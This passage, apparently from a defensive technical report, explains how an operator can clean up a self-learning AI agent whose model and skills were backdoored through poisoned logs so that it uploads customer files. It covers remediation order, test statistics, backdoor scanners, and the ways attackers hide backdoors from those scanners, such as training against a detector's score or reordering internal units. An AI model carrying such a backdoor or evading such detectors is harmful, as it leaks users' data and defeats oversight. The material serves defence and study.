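2. Disable persistent code, such as scripts, hooks, scheduled jobs and installed packages, which can run whether or not the agent is learning. Disable the infected skills too, and remove the payload from start-up files and text memory, so that a new model doesn't read it.
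3. Clean the model or replace it.
4. Rebuild the useful skills with the clean model, using only sources that the lineage search did not mark as bad.
5. Resume learning in stages. Start with skill creation, because an operator can read and delete a bad skill. Resume fine-tuning later, using only logs written after step 4, and save a checkpoint before each run.

If data are leaking, the operator should block the outgoing traffic before doing any of this. Each step can fail if the operator takes it too early:

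| Mistake | What can go wrong at the printer company |
|---|---|
| Replacing the model while learning continues | Friday's run trains the replacement on the same poisoned logs |
| Rebuilding skills while persistent code is active | The nightly script keeps uploading files, and a compromised package could put a malicious skill back |
| Rebuilding skills with the old model | The backdoored model may add the upload to the rebuilt skills |
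| Resuming all learning at once | If the uploads return, the operator can't tell whether a skill or the new weights caused them, and new poisoned logs are already accumulating |

This order follows from the links between the stores, but none of the studies tested it as a whole. Different people can disable scripts and replace the model at the same time, because neither job depends on the other. Cleaning the model before rebuilding the skills matters only if a backdoored model writes infected skills. A company that needs several weeks to retrain could avoid that risk by having people, or a model from another supplier, rebuild the most important skills in the meantime.

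Before the last step, the company should also fix what allowed the infection to spread. Ying and colleagues recommend recording where each skill came from, withdrawing everything derived from a bad record, and checking a skill's behaviour when an agent uses it. Without these controls, another poisoned web page could start the same cycle.

### What a clean test result can show

After each step, the operator will want to test whether the harmful behaviour has stopped. If the true rate of the behaviour is $p$, the chance of seeing none of it in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

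$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests without a single trigger | Highest compatible rate | Possible leaks with 20 relevant customers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Three or four a day |
| 100 | 3% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 50 days |

(A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider, which would raise the first limit to 22%.) The upper limit on the leak rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

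These limits apply only to the kinds of input the operator tested. If one in 10,000 ordinary requests contains the trigger, a random sample of 100 requests has only a 1% chance of including it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to bring up whales when a trigger was present. The model did so in 94% of answers to prompts with the trigger and 0% of answers to prompts without it, so someone who tested only prompts without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

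The printer company has a better starting point, because its logs show which requests led to uploads. It can replay those requests in a sandbox with fake files and vary the wording. An approximate trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) found that a single piece of a five-token trigger worked about half the time in the paper's smallest model. Another model, Phi-4-mini, responded much less to incomplete triggers, so the tests should also include exact copies of the logged requests.

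The company should test the complete agent, not only its model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that attackers can spread a trigger over several parts of a prompt or phrase it to blend in with legitimate text. A test that changes only the customer's message could miss a trigger that also depends on the system prompt or a tool's output. The company also has to repeat the tests for every new checkpoint.

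The Gaussian-noise test can't help a company that discovers an infection afterwards, because someone has to add the noise before training.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A company that suspects a model but has no record of any bad behaviour has nothing to replay, so it has to search for the backdoor instead. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on this problem from 2020 in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that reconstructing the trigger was the most successful approach. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but became much less effective in large models.

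Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner reconstructs triggers by relying on models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects strings that recur in the output. It adds each string to simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model makes little use of the string when processing the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers. It then tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

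The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but its final test needs a way to measure suspicious changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. An operator worried about uploads would need a third, based on tool calls. The method also depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor they had trained (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

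BAIT, a method from the TrojAI programme, reconstructs the attacker's intended answer rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden answer and checks whether the model then predicts the rest with unusual confidence. In tests on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, where 1 means every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one and 0.5 is chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results on their own models, where BAIT's detection rates ranged from 43% to 92%. Those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models they list, so they may be slightly off. BAIT also assumes that the attacker's answer is always the same, but the contents of a stolen file differ from one customer to the next.

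Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers when they already knew the harmful action, a situation close to the printer company's. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier run on these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes from 2024 that detected a sleeper agent's harmful state with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that this result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known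 probe.

Some evidence already supports that warning. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried similar probes on a model with a backdoor planted through human feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. On new prompts, a large difference between the two models' activations suggests that the suspect model is behaving unusually. The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to read, and related topics can rank highly even if the exact trigger isn't among them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor about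 Harry Potter and 0.40 for a sleeper agent, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for random orderings. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so an auditor with a less suitable collection might do worse.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning leaves a record in the difference between the old and new weights. The method in *Watch the Weights* checks each new input against the main directions of this difference, so it can stop an attack in progress but can't certify a model in advance.

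The monitor also needs a lot of ordinary traffic to learn which values are normal. If it tracks $t$ directions and has seen $n$ inputs, Zhong and Raghunathan prove that its false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. With the 40 directions per layer that they use, a model with 32 layers would need around 256,000 inputs to lower this limit to 1%. The actual rate may be much lower, but a company with 4,000 logs can't rely on that. When Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on agents, it flagged nearly every harmless task.

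*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares these scores with those from about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, the models were small (versions of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium) and the task was artificial.

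| Method | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect's weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| BAIT, described by Reese and colleagues | The suspect's output probabilities | AUC of 0.98 on 125 models | Included in the AUC |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | The suspect's weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | A ranking, with no detection rate | No rate given |
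| Weight monitoring, Zhong and Raghunathan | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and ordinary traffic | 93–100% of inputs with a trigger | Under 1% of ordinary inputs |
| Trigger reading, Khilar | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and about five clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because so few models were tested. By the same calculation as for clean tests, no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, and none in 6 models with a rate of up to 39%.

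The choice of clean models also matters. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a trigger that both models had learned to recognise, whether or not it caused harm. The printer company's error code could produce the same false alarm, because a support model trained on clean logs would also learn to recognise it.

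### Attackers who know the method

In the same comparison, the best weight-based method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise them in a long list. The researchers also found ways to hide the backdoors. When they trained the whale model to give whale words a very low probability on ordinary prompts, a method that compares output probabilities ranked the best whale word 8,582nd instead of first, but the main weight-based method was largely unaffected. Reordering the network's internal units hid a backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from those that compare outputs or activations. An auditor should therefore use at least one method of each type, although an attacker might combine both tricks.

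Khilar added the trigger-reading method's score as a penalty during training. The method then found neither of the two backdoors tested at any penalty strength, and the attack still worked every time. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs do not cover backdoors learned from poisoned training data.

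A backdoor that a company has accidentally trained into its own model should be easier to find, because nobody designed it to evade a particular detector. The company also has the earlier weights and may be able to train a control model on logs without uploads. But if it has a clean checkpoint, restoring it is safer than relying on a scanner, particularly since Reese and colleagues still consider the complete removal of a known backdoor unsolved. Scanners are more useful for a model from an outside supplier, when the buyer has no clean version to restore.
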